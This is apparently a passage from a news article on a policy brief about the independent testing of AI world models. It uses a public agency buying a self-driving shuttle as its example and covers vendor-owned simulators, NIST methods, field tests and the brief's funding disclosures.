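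The gap in independent testing may be harder to close. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. They describe a public agency that wants to buy a self-driving shuttle. The agency needs to know how the shuttle handles rare dangers, and only simulation can supply enough of them. But the best simulator usually belongs to the vendor, because it depends on private details of the shuttle's sensors and known faults. The agency may then be unable to tell whether the shuttle is robust or does well only under conditions the vendor selected.

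The brief recommends that both the evaluator and the choice of test conditions be independent of the vendor. An agency that relies on a vendor's simulation should be able to examine it and should pair it with real-world tests. The brief also calls for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop shared methods, and for existing safety regimes to keep requiring field tests until those methods are ready. The brief discloses that its institute has received money from Nvidia and Google, and Li runs a company that builds world models. Such companies could gain from the public spending on data and simulation that the brief also recommends, but they have less to gain from letting outsiders choose the tests.
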